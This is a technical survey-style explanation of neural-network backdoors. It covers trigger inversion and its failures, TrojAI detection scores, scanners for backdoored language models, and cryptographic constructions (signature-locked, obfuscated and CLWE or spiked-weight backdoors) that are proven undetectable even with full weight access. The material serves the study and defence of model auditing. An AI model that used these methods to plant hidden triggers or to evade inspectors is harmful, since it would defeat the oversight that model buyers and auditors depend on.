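A backdoor need not have either property. The same team's attack, GRASP, changes how the model behaves around backdoor instances, and it evaded searches that rely on gradual improvement. Other attackers train the network to reject all but a very specific patch. In object detection, where a model labels several things in one picture, inversion often recovers only an approximation of such a patch that works 50% to 70% of the time. Adversarial patches can also work more than 50% of the time against detectors without a backdoor, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether a detector has one. In 2026, Choudhary and colleagues hid a backdoor in a few weights, and Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN detected it little better than chance.

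### A working trigger may not be the attacker's

The formula that Wang and colleagues minimise depends only on the model and some clean images, so the search does not favour the attacker's key over other triggers that work. If half of the attacker's patch is enough to force the label, the size penalty favours the half. If the network also responds to an unrelated coloured pattern, like the substitute triggers that Sun and colleagues made by hand, the search may return that instead.

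For a bank deciding whether to accept delivery, a tiny change that gets almost every application approved is a good reason to refuse the classifier, whether or not Snoogle uses the same change. Having the right trigger matters a lot to a bank that is already using the classifier and wants to block the attack. A filter that rejects applications containing the trigger the bank has found may let all of Snoogle's customers through, because their applications contain a different one. Searching the bank's records for the trigger it found also won't show who has bought a "cleaned" profile.

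The trigger a defender finds can still help repair the model. Reese and colleagues report that one team retrained text classifiers using triggers recovered from them, and the attack's success rate fell from 98.7% to 5.8%. Retraining against one trigger doesn't guarantee such a drop, since Abad and colleagues found that alternative triggers often still worked after a network had learned to ignore the original.

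A trigger may also work even though no attacker planted it. Networks without backdoors learn shortcuts from their data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds, and an inversion tool can mistake one of these "natural triggers" for a backdoor. A method called Ex-Ray checks for this by comparing two sets of neurons. The first set distinguishes two classes, so swapping those neurons' values between images of the two classes also swaps their labels. The second contains the neurons that the suspicious trigger affects. If the sets overlap heavily, the trigger is probably just a strong concentration of the target class's own features. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%, which suggests that natural triggers had caused many of its errors.

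### Detection rates in public evaluations

The largest public evaluation is TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Teams submitted detection software, and the organisers ran it on models the teams had not seen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

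TrojAI mainly scores detectors by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. The table shows the best results from three teams in the 17 rounds for which the report's chapter on trigger inversion gives scores.

| Task | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2020–2022 | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
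| Text tasks such as sentiment analysis, 2021–2022 | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detection, 2022–2023 | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Agents in a simple game world, 2023 | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Android apps and network traffic, 2023–2024 | 2 | 0.99 and 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | 1 | 1.00 |

Even without the attacker's key or the poisoned training data, in most rounds the detectors ranked a backdoored model above a clean one more than nine times out of ten. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models. For the kinds of backdoor tested, which networks mostly learned from poisoned data, keeping the key secret gave the attacker little protection against a defender who had the weights.

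Some of the scores, however, come from methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. One team measured how strongly each part of the scene affected the game-playing agents' decisions and found that backdoored agents had a distorted response to dangers such as lava.

Unlike an ordinary buyer, the teams could also train their detectors on example models labelled as clean or backdoored. One team reported that its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of examples. Detectors trained this way had an advantage in one object-detection round because all the models shared a single data set and had one of two architectures. Someone who has downloaded one unusual medical classifier may have no comparable models to train a detector on.

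False alarms are a bigger problem outside a competition. Half of the models in a typical TrojAI set have backdoors, but the share on a public repository is presumably far smaller. Suppose it is one in a thousand, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 90 backdoored models and 9,990 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The detector would be much more useful to the bank, which has one model to check and reasons to distrust the supplier.

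### Reconstructing triggers in language models

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images because a search can't adjust a word in small steps, as it can a pixel's brightness. The number of possible triggers also grows exponentially with trigger length. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 30,000ᵏ for a trigger of k tokens (words or parts of words), or more than 10²² for five tokens.

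*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that avoids most of this search by using the fact that backdoored models tend to leak their poisoning samples. The scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and records its outputs. It collects phrases that recur in these outputs and tests which ones have the effects of a trigger. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make its output more predictable and change its answer sharply.

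The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. In a harder task, where the trigger made the model write insecure code, the scanner found working triggers in five of six models. Four of these triggers contained much or all of the real one. The fifth didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

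A defender can also look for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues do with a tool called BAIT. Once a backdoored model has produced the first token of the attacker's sentence, the rest tends to follow with high probability, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and looks for continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability. It achieved a perfect score in TrojAI's language-model round, where the backdoors produced fixed sentences. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured lower detection rates for BAIT on their own models, between 43% and 92% depending on the model family, and for one family it did not finish within 24 hours.

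Searches work less well when the backdoor changes how a model behaves without making it repeat a fixed sentence. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model for comparison. Three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found generic jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that get a model to drop its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

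Trying tokens one by one worked better. Hughes and colleagues ranked about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But they had put the trigger on the list themselves, whereas a defender would have to find it. A defender could try every token in the vocabulary to find a one-token trigger, but not every possible five-token phrase. A high rank also means little when nearly every token produces the bad behaviour. In one model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens made it call harmful messages safe.

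Some triggers are a topic or a situation instead of a fixed phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from the model's internal activity when the bad behaviour was already known, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A trigger based on meaning is also hard for the attacker to keep narrow. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases for Joe Biden, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, in up to 97% of cases. A defender who tried the names of a few American presidents would have found the backdoor without knowing which one the attacker had chosen.

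A search can also get close to the key without finding anything that works. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Its method ranked a group of similar phrases first, including "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. An investigator would have had a good idea of what to try next, but no demonstration that the model had a backdoor.

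## Keys that cannot be read from the model: digital signatures

A backdoored classifier must contain whatever it uses to recognise backdoor instances, so a defender with the weights can read it, just as they can read the checksum's secret bits. Snoogle therefore needs a test that doesn't reveal the key needed to pass it, even to a defender who can read the whole model.

### A password, a hash and a public key

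The simplest way to lock a backdoor is with a password. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a loan classifier that checks for a password in the least significant bits of an application, the bits that change its numbers the least. If the password is there, the classifier returns whatever answer the neighbouring bits specify. A black-box tester would have to guess the password, but anyone who can see inside the model can copy the password and use it on any application.

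Snoogle could instead store a hash of the password made with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The model would hash the relevant bits of each application and compare the result with the stored value. Someone who read the weights would find that value but couldn't feasibly work out a password that produces it.

This protection ends the first time anyone uses the key, because every backdoored input has to contain the password. A customer who has bought one "cleaned" profile can copy the password into any other application.

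To prevent copying, Snoogle needs a different proof for each application, and the model must be able to check every proof without containing the means to make one. Digital signatures meet both requirements. The model stores a public verification key, and Snoogle keeps a separate signing key that never appears in the model or in any backdoor instance.

### How a digital signature works

A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms:

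- Gen produces a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk.
- Sign(sk, m) takes a message m and returns a signature σ.
- Verify(vk, m, σ) accepts or rejects the signature.

Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the signer can make it. Leslie Lamport published a scheme in 1979 that achieves this using only a one-way hash. To sign a three-bit message, the signer picks six random secrets, two for each position, with one standing for 0 and the other for 1. The verification key is the list of the six secrets' hashes.

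To sign 101, the signer reveals the secrets for a 1 in the first position, a 0 in the second and a 1 in the third. Anyone can hash these secrets and compare the hashes with the list. A forger who wants to sign 100 lacks the secret for a 0 in the third position. The signer can use the keys only once, because signatures on 101 and 010 would together reveal all six secrets. Later schemes remove this limit, and cryptographers have proved that such schemes exist if one-way functions do.

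The backdoor needs a strongly unforgeable signature scheme. In the definition, a forger has vk and can request signatures on messages of their choice, picking each message after seeing the earlier signatures. The forger wins by producing a message-signature pair that Verify accepts and that was not among the pairs they received. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger has only a negligible chance of winning. Even a new signature on an old message counts as a win. If it didn't, an outsider might be able to turn one backdoor instance into another by slightly altering its signature.

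### Building the signature into a classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues treat the input as a string of d bits and divide it into three parts, x = (w, y, σ). The last part, σ, has n bits, the length of a signature. The middle part, y, is a single bit, and w is everything else. Starting from any classifier h, they build

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

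The backdoor key is sk. To get an application approved, Snoogle leaves w alone, sets y to 0 so the output will be +1, signs (w, y), and writes the signature over the last n bits. For a refusal, it sets y to 1. This changes at most n + 1 bits. With a 512-bit signature, about half of the bits will already be right, so Snoogle changes about 256 on average.

The trigger set consists of all inputs with a valid signature. Every application is close to a member of this set that has the same w. But if each message has exactly one valid 512-bit signature, a random input is in the set with probability 2⁻⁵¹².

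The signature covers w, so it does not work on a different application. If a customer copies the signature from a cleaned profile onto a friend's application, the classifier gives its ordinary answer.

This requires an input with room for a signature. Changing a requested amount of $20,000 to something below $20,100 can hide fewer than seven bits, so the bank's short application form would not be enough. A photo has plenty of room, as does a long list of precise measurements. For example, 20 numbers with 32 unimportant bits each would provide 640 bits.

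### Why black-box testing fails

If the bank had an efficient black-box test that flagged the backdoored classifier 10% more often than an honest one, someone could use that test to forge signatures.

The forger starts with only vk. They train an ordinary classifier h and add the verification circuit, which doesn't need sk. They then run the bank's test on the resulting classifier, answer its queries, and check each query for a valid signature.

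As long as the test submits no valid signature, it gets exactly the answers that h would have given, so it can't tell the two classifiers apart. To achieve a 10% difference, it must therefore submit a valid signature in at least 10% of runs. The forger copies the signature in each of those runs, so it succeeds at least 10% of the time, contrary to the assumption that the signature scheme is unforgeable. The same argument applies to any advantage that isn't negligible.

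The proof doesn't depend on how h works or who trained it. Snoogle can add the circuit to any finished classifier without seeing the training data.

### What white-box access yields

With a small change, the argument also applies to a defender who has the weights. Instead of answering queries, the forger can give the defender the whole model, because the only key in it is vk. If the defender found an input on which h̃ and h differ, that input would contain a forged signature. So if the signature scheme is secure, no efficient method can find such an input, even with full access to the weights. This includes trigger inversion and any search method invented later.

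The defender can still see that the classifier has a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the verification circuit, which sits beside the original network and can take over its output. Someone who recognises the circuit learns which bits hold the signature and how y selects the answer. They can also run Verify themselves to check whether any given application is a backdoor instance.

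Finding the circuit is enough for a bank that can still refuse delivery. A bank that wants to demonstrate the attack can point to the circuit and explain exactly what a backdoor instance would look like, but it can't produce one.

Snoogle could try to make the circuit less conspicuous. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. A signature in this version is a list of zeros and ones that solves a set of equations

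m·Aᵢ·σ = tᵢ (mod q)

where the tables of numbers Aᵢ and the targets tᵢ are public. "Mod q" means that only the remainder after division by q matters. Finding a solution made of zeros and ones is hard without the signing key, and so is finding one that satisfies the equations only approximately.

A network can check these equations in four layers. The first multiplies each message bit by each signature bit. The second adds up the products, subtracts the targets and applies a sine function, which is close to zero exactly when the result is close to a multiple of q. The third tests whether each sine is small enough, and the fourth checks that they all pass. These are ordinary network operations and add no depth to a network that already has at least four layers. But Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that the circuit would be hard to distinguish from the rest of the network.

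### Inputs that are not zeros and ones

The security of a signature scheme concerns strings of bits, but a neural network will usually accept any number. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) show that this difference can break security. They built the standard cipher AES out of ReLUs, the units in most modern networks, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The resulting network worked correctly on bits, but by submitting other numbers they recovered the cipher's secret key every time.

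In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk on the same research, Shamir gives the simpler example of a single ReLU that outputs zero for every string of n bits except one secret string. A tester who can submit only bits needs on the order of 2ⁿ queries to find the secret string, but one who can submit any numbers needs only n. The tester sets every entry to 0.5, raises one entry by n, and looks at the output. It is positive if the secret string has a 1 in that position and zero if it has a 0. Repeating this for each position reveals the whole string.

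A verification circuit has no secret to extract, but it might still accept a list of fractions that is not a valid signature. Unforgeability doesn't rule this out. Hard threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, could convert every entry to a bit before verification. ReLUs cannot do this perfectly, because their output changes continuously.

As a repair, Gerault and colleagues add layers that push low entries to 0 and high entries to 1, and that force the circuit's output to zero if any entry is between 0.33 and 0.66. An outsider who got past this version with fractional entries could round them to bits and obtain an ordinary forgery. The number of added layers is fixed, and the number of added units grows only in proportion to the number of inputs and outputs.

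Shamir calls the 2022 construction technically correct because it considers only zeros and ones. The guarantee that no defender can find an input that activates the backdoor therefore depends on careful engineering as well as on the signature scheme. Even the repaired circuits may need more work. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, report an attack on the protected version of AES that uses floating-point numbers, the rounded values with which computers represent real numbers. AES is a cipher, so the attack doesn't show that anyone can forge a signature in the same way.

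### Why old backdoor instances do not help

The formal definition of non-replicability compares two outsiders who both have the full model. One of them can also send inputs x₁, …, x_q to the key holder and receive their backdoor instances x̃₁, …, x̃_q. Each outsider tries to produce two inputs, x* and x̃*, that are at most γ apart but get different labels, where γ is the largest change the key holder makes to an input.

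A backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient outsider who sees instances, there is an efficient outsider who doesn't see any and does almost as well:

Pr[success with instances] − Pr[success without instances] ≤ a negligible amount

The definition is a comparison because a classifier may have ordinary adversarial examples, which either outsider might find. Requiring that nobody can produce a new pair could therefore be impossible to satisfy. If an honest training method guarantees that there are no adversarial examples, the definition then implies that nobody without the key can find a misclassified neighbour for any input of the backdoored classifier.

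The outsider may not submit a received instance as x̃*, since anyone could pair an old instance with some other nearby input and call the pair new. As written, this rule still lets the outsider submit the received instance as x* and its unaltered original as x̃*. Excluding received instances from both positions closes this loophole, and the proof then works as follows.

If an outsider who has seen backdoored instances produced a pair containing a new valid signature, a forger could run the same procedure, request the signatures needed to supply those instances, and obtain a forgery. So, except with negligible probability, the outsider's pair is an ordinary adversarial example of h, unrelated to signatures.

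The other outsider can find such a pair too. They generate their own signing and verification keys, put the verification key into a copy of the model, and run the first outsider's procedure on the copy. Whenever the procedure needs a backdoor instance, they make one with their own signing key. The resulting pair doesn't depend on either set of keys, so it also works on Snoogle's model. Snoogle's instances therefore give the first outsider no advantage, and a customer who has bought a thousand cleaned profiles is no better able to clean another.

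### A signature backdoor in an image classifier

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a version of the signature backdoor for photos. The attacker hides a message and its signature in the lowest bits of the pixels, where people can't see them. A decoder extracts both and passes them to a separate verifier block beside the network. If the signature is valid, the verifier swaps two of the network's output scores so that the image gets a wrong label.

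The backdoor was tested with ResNet-18, a standard image network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the clean network labelled 92.26% of images correctly. The backdoored model's accuracy fell to 0.80% when the images carried a valid signature. On the larger photos of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 80.11% to 1.03%.

Ed25519, the shorter signature scheme, needs 512 bits. Dilithium2, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, needs about 19,000, too many for a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 colour values. On ImageNet, both schemes gave the same accuracy.

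When the signature was in the wrong pixels, accuracy was the same as for a clean network. A single misplaced pixel stopped the backdoor from firing. This shows that the decoder requires an exact match, unlike the patch triggers that tolerate shifts and recolouring. The experiment doesn't test whether an outsider can forge a signature, and the evidence on that comes from cryptography.

The backdoor also slows the model down. With Dilithium2 and ResNet-18, extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running the network normally. The proof of black-box undetectability covers only the classifier's answers, so a tester who measures response times might notice the delay. Ngo and colleagues expect faster decoding to reduce it, and they acknowledge that the scheme works only if the defender has no white-box access.

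Their attack also appears to lose non-replicability. They sign a message made up of a text chosen by the attacker and the image's true label. Nothing in the message depends on the rest of the image, and the verifier doesn't check that it belongs to that image. Someone who obtains one backdoored image could copy its hidden bits into another photo, and the verifier would accept them. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by signing the rest of the input.

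### Hiding the lock with obfuscation

Kalavasis and colleagues also hide the verification circuit, using program obfuscation, which makes a program's code unintelligible without changing its behavior. They use a form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which of them an obfuscated circuit came from.

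This is not enough by itself, because a clean classifier and a backdoored one give different outputs on backdoor instances. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this problem by adding something like the hash lock. A pseudorandom generator G stretches a seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones. The model stores G(s) for a secret seed s. The backdoor activates only if the input contains both a valid signature and a seed that G maps to the stored string.

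The proof compares this model with one in which a truly random string replaces G(s). With λ = 128, there are 2¹²⁸ seeds but 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the chance that any seed generates the random string is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Almost certainly, then, no input can trigger the second model's backdoor.

The clean classifier and the dud therefore give the same output on every input, so once they have the same size, obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. The dud and the backdoored classifier differ only in whether the stored string is random or comes from G, and no efficient test can tell which it is. So no efficient test can distinguish the clean classifier from the backdoored one, even with access to every weight.

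The backdoor is also non-replicable, because a customer who copies the seed from a cleaned profile still needs a new signature for each application. Kalavasis and colleagues say that non-replicability depends on obfuscation, since a reader could otherwise see the secret signing key. But their formula puts only the public key into the circuit, so non-replicability should hold without obfuscation.

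To apply this to a neural network, the construction converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts it back into a network. An honest company follows these same steps, while Snoogle also adds the backdoor before obfuscating. The conversions introduce rounding errors, which can be made as small as desired by using more bits of precision.

The same paper extends the method to language models. A prompt has no unimportant low-order bits, so the attacker has to hide the seed in the wording, for example by using a correctly spelled word for 0 and a common typo for 1. This version leaves out the signature, so anyone who decodes one such prompt can reuse its seed. Draguns and colleagues (2024) also applied the idea of a cryptographic lock to language models.

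Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in this theorem must themselves contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem therefore shows that a backdoored model looks like other obfuscated models, but not that it looks like a network straight out of training. They also describe such constructions as far from practical, and Choudhary and colleagues call this kind of obfuscation impractical.

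Kalavasis and colleagues argue that an honest company has good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting its trade secrets and training data. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source. The argument is reasonable for software in general, but weaker when a buyer has asked for the weights in order to inspect them. If the bank ordered an ordinary network and receives an obfuscated one, it can refuse delivery simply because it can't read the network.

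## Keys hidden in the weights of an ordinary-looking model

The bank is less likely to refuse the network if Snoogle delivers exactly the kind it ordered, with no obfuscation or extra circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor this way in two simple kinds of network whose first layer consists of random numbers. Snoogle draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution, which depends on a secret direction in the space of inputs. That direction is the backdoor key. The weights look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the key, but anyone who has it can confirm in seconds that someone rigged them.

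### What white-box undetectability requires

Let Train be the honest training algorithm, which takes labelled data and returns a classifier h. Snoogle runs a different algorithm, Backdoor, which returns a classifier h̃ and a key. The backdoor is white-box undetectable with respect to Train if, for every source of data and every efficient test A that receives the complete model,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

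The test A outputs 1 to raise an alarm, and its advantage is the difference between the two probabilities. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues also give the test the training data.

The guarantee is always relative to a particular training algorithm, Train. A first layer of random numbers that is normal for one algorithm would be very suspicious from another.

The definition also covers tests that aren't designed to find backdoors. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably lower accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues define a much weaker form of undetectability for defenders who see only averages such as the error rate. A backdoor that fails this form also fails the white-box form.

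### Random Fourier features

Rahimi and Recht introduced the random Fourier features method in 2007. The network has one hidden layer. For each neuron in it, the algorithm draws a list g of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and a random phase b between 0 and 1. It never changes them afterwards. The neuron's output for an input x is the feature

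φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

where ⟨g, x⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of g and x and adding up the products. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ, and the label is the sign of the sum of all the wᵢφᵢ(x).

Snoogle picks a secret vector s and draws each g from the normal distribution restricted to lists for which ⟨g, s⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 7.5. It does everything else honestly. To use the backdoor, it adds s to the input:

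φ(x + s) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2π⟨g, s⟩) ≈ −φ(x)

A cosine repeats after one full turn and changes sign after half a turn. Since ⟨g, s⟩ is a whole number of turns plus a half, adding s to the input changes the feature's sign. For example, if ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1, the feature is cos(0.2π), or about 0.81. If ⟨g, s⟩ is 3.5, the altered input gives cos(7.2π), or about −0.81. This happens in every neuron, so the weighted sum changes sign whatever the output weights are, and the label flips.

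The match with half-integers is only approximate, so an input whose sum is very close to zero might not flip. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training leaves every input's sum at least a small margin away from zero, and they keep the approximation error within that margin.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a variant in which ⟨g, s⟩ is close to a whole number. Adding s to an input then leaves every feature unchanged, so the attacker can create pairs of very different inputs that get the same output.

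### Hiding the direction with Continuous Learning With Errors

If each neuron's list g is a point in d-dimensional space, Snoogle's points lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to s. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". It comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which asks for a way to tell two sources of pairs (y, z) apart. In both, y is a list of d standard normal numbers. In the first source, z is a random number between 0 and 1. In the second,

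z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1)

where u is a secret direction of length 1, γ is a scale of at least 2√d, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. Keeping just the pairs with z close to 1/2 leaves lists y that lie in layers, with s = γu.

The argument for security starts by supposing that the bank has an efficient test that recognises Snoogle's classifiers. Someone with a batch of lists of unknown origin could then tell whether they were normal or layered by using them as a hidden layer, training the output weights honestly, and running the bank's test on the resulting classifier. A 2021 result turns any efficient method for telling the two kinds of list apart into an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in every lattice. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers assumes that no such algorithm exists.

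The first step works for any data and any method of training the output weights. Snoogle tampers only with the random numbers, and it can show them to the bank without revealing anything, since they are the weights the bank already has.

### Why spectral tests fail

A spectral test looks for directions in which the weights have unusual variance. Along any direction perpendicular to s, Snoogle's lists follow the normal distribution. Along s they sit in layers, but the layers are so close together and so evenly spaced that the mean and variance almost exactly match those of the normal distribution. A key with 100 entries has a length of 2√100 = 20, so the layers are 1/20 apart, and the variance along s differs from 1 by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

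To find the layers, a defender has to look at the fractional part of ⟨g, s⟩, which requires knowing s almost exactly. If the guess for s is only three degrees off, the layers blur together and become almost undetectable. In 100 dimensions, trying directions three degrees apart would take more than 10¹²⁰ guesses, and the defender can't use a wrong guess to tell whether the next one is closer.

Enough neurons contain the information needed to identify s, but the obstacle is computing time. Earlier work proved that algorithms relying only on averages over the samples need more than polynomial time for closely related problems. Goldwasser and colleagues take this as evidence, separate from the lattice assumption, that spectral methods and several similar families of algorithms would fail.

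### How small the key can be

Adding a key with d non-zero entries changes the whole input. Goldwasser and colleagues make the change smaller by putting the layers in a few randomly chosen entries and using ordinary normally distributed numbers for the rest. For an input with D entries and any fixed whole number c, the key has D^(1/c) non-zero entries. With D = 10,000 and c = 4, the key changes 10 entries of the input and has a length of about 6.3.

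In a real network, a key might have only 10 nonzero entries out of 10,000. The security proof would then rest on a lattice problem in 10 dimensions, which any computer can solve. A defender would still have to find the right 10 entries among about 3 × 10³³ possible choices, but the proof does not establish that this search is hard. Lattice cryptography normally uses at least several hundred dimensions, so a cautious Snoogle would want a key with at least that many nonzero entries. A loan application with five fields is far too short for such a key.

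### Random ReLU networks and sparse PCA

The second construction uses a hidden layer of ReLUs, so the features are ReLU(⟨g, x⟩), again with random g. The classifier averages them and returns +1 if the average exceeds a threshold chosen from the data.

An honest trainer draws g from the standard normal distribution, written N(0, I). Snoogle draws it from

N(0, I + θννᵀ)

where ν is a secret vector of length 1 with only k non-zero entries. This is a "spiked covariance": the weights have variance 1 + θ along ν and variance 1 in every direction at right angles to it. Snoogle can produce such a list by taking an honest one and adding a random multiple of ν.

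To use the key, Snoogle adds λν to the input, where λ sets the size of the change. For an input of length 1, the average feature is normally about 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 3, it rises to about 1.74, which can exceed the threshold. Adding any other vector of length 3 would raise the average to about 1.26, so part of the increase does not depend on the key. The backdoor can only change the classification from −1 to +1.

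Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. "Sparse PCA" here means deciding whether samples have a spike, or extra variance, along some unknown direction with few non-zero entries. An ordinary spectral test can miss a weak spike because measured variances are noisy, which Eggen and colleagues explain with the Marchenko–Pastur law. In a large honest network with as many neurons as input entries, the measured variances range from about 0 to about 4 by chance, so a direction with a true variance of 1.5 does not stand out. Testing every set of 100 entries out of 10,000 would reveal more, but there are about 10²⁴² such sets.

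The evidence that no fast detector for sparse spikes exists comes from the planted clique problem. In a network of n people, each pair is acquainted with probability 1/2. Someone then secretly picks k of them and makes them all acquainted with one another. Theorists conjecture that no efficient algorithm can tell this network from an unaltered one when k is well below √n, for instance 100 people in a million. A fast enough detector for sparse spikes would refute the conjecture.

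The parameters need more care than the 2022 paper gives them. It allows a constant θ, a number of neurons proportional to d, and k equal to d raised to any power below 1/2. Take a million input entries, a million neurons, θ = 1 and k = 32, roughly the fourth root of a million. If ν's non-zero entries are equal in size, the weights attached to each of those 32 inputs have a variance of about 1.031, compared with 1 for the other inputs. The sampling error of a variance measured over a million weights is only about 0.0014, so a defender who checks the inputs one at a time will find all 32. With k = 1,000, the excess variance is 0.001, too small to distinguish from sampling error. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise this construction, and they only sketch its proof.

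### A vanishing advantage and a negligible one

The two constructions also differ in how well they hide the key. Under the lattice assumption, the best test's advantage against the Fourier backdoor is negligible. For the ReLU backdoor, Eggen and colleagues point out that the advantage is only o(1), meaning that it tends to zero as the network grows, but possibly very slowly, for example as 1/log n. This guarantee is weaker than the 2022 paper's definition of undetectability.

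A crude test shows why the sparse PCA backdoor can't meet cryptographic standards of undetectability. The defender adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights, and the spike raises the expected total by θ for each neuron. In a network with a million inputs and a million neurons, θ = 1 gives this test an advantage of about 0.28, so the backdoor is far from undetectable. With θ = 0.01 the advantage falls to about 0.003, but a cryptographer would expect something more like 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

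A smaller θ also makes the key less useful. In the 2022 analysis, λ must exceed 1/θ, so at θ = 0.01 Snoogle would have to add a vector more than 100 times as long as the input.

An advantage of 0.003 is useless to a bank judging one model. A public repository that receives tens of thousands of models from the same source could combine the evidence and notice that something was wrong with the batch. If the advantage were negligible, the repository could learn nothing this way.

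### Extending the spike to trained classifiers

Most classifiers don't keep a random first layer. In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues published a version for image classifiers that someone has already trained honestly. Such a classifier has an encoder, which computes the image's features, followed by one or more fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes a weighted sum of all its inputs. The attack leaves the encoder alone. In the later layers it changes the weights w of selected neurons to

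w + η + ξ·s

Here η is a list of independent normal random numbers, each with variance τ², s is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, and ξ is a random number with variance σ², drawn separately for each neuron.

The attacker then searches for one small change to the pixels that moves the encoder's features along s for any image. Neurons with a large positive ξ respond strongly to this movement. If there is another layer, those neurons define its secret direction. In the last layer, the attacker gives the largest ξ to the target label. Clean images' features have only a small component along s, so in theory the backdoor hardly affects them.

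Nobody knows the distribution that honestly trained weights follow, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a reference that has weights w + η. The noise η serves only this comparison and does not help the attack. Subtracting w and dividing by τ leaves pure noise for the reference, and noise with a spike of strength θ = σ²/τ² for the backdoored model. Telling the two apart is therefore the sparse PCA problem. The distinguishing advantage is again o(1), and Choudhary and colleagues state that this method cannot give a cryptographically negligible bound.

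They tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The image datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). The trigger changed each colour value by at most 24 out of 255. All figures in the table are percentages, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the attack's success rate after a defender fine-tuned the fully connected layers by training them for another 20 passes over a few hundred clean images.

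| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
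| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 but was less reliable elsewhere. On traffic signs, the success rate varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs. Fine-tuning nearly removed some backdoors and left others intact, so neither defenders nor attackers can rely on its effect.

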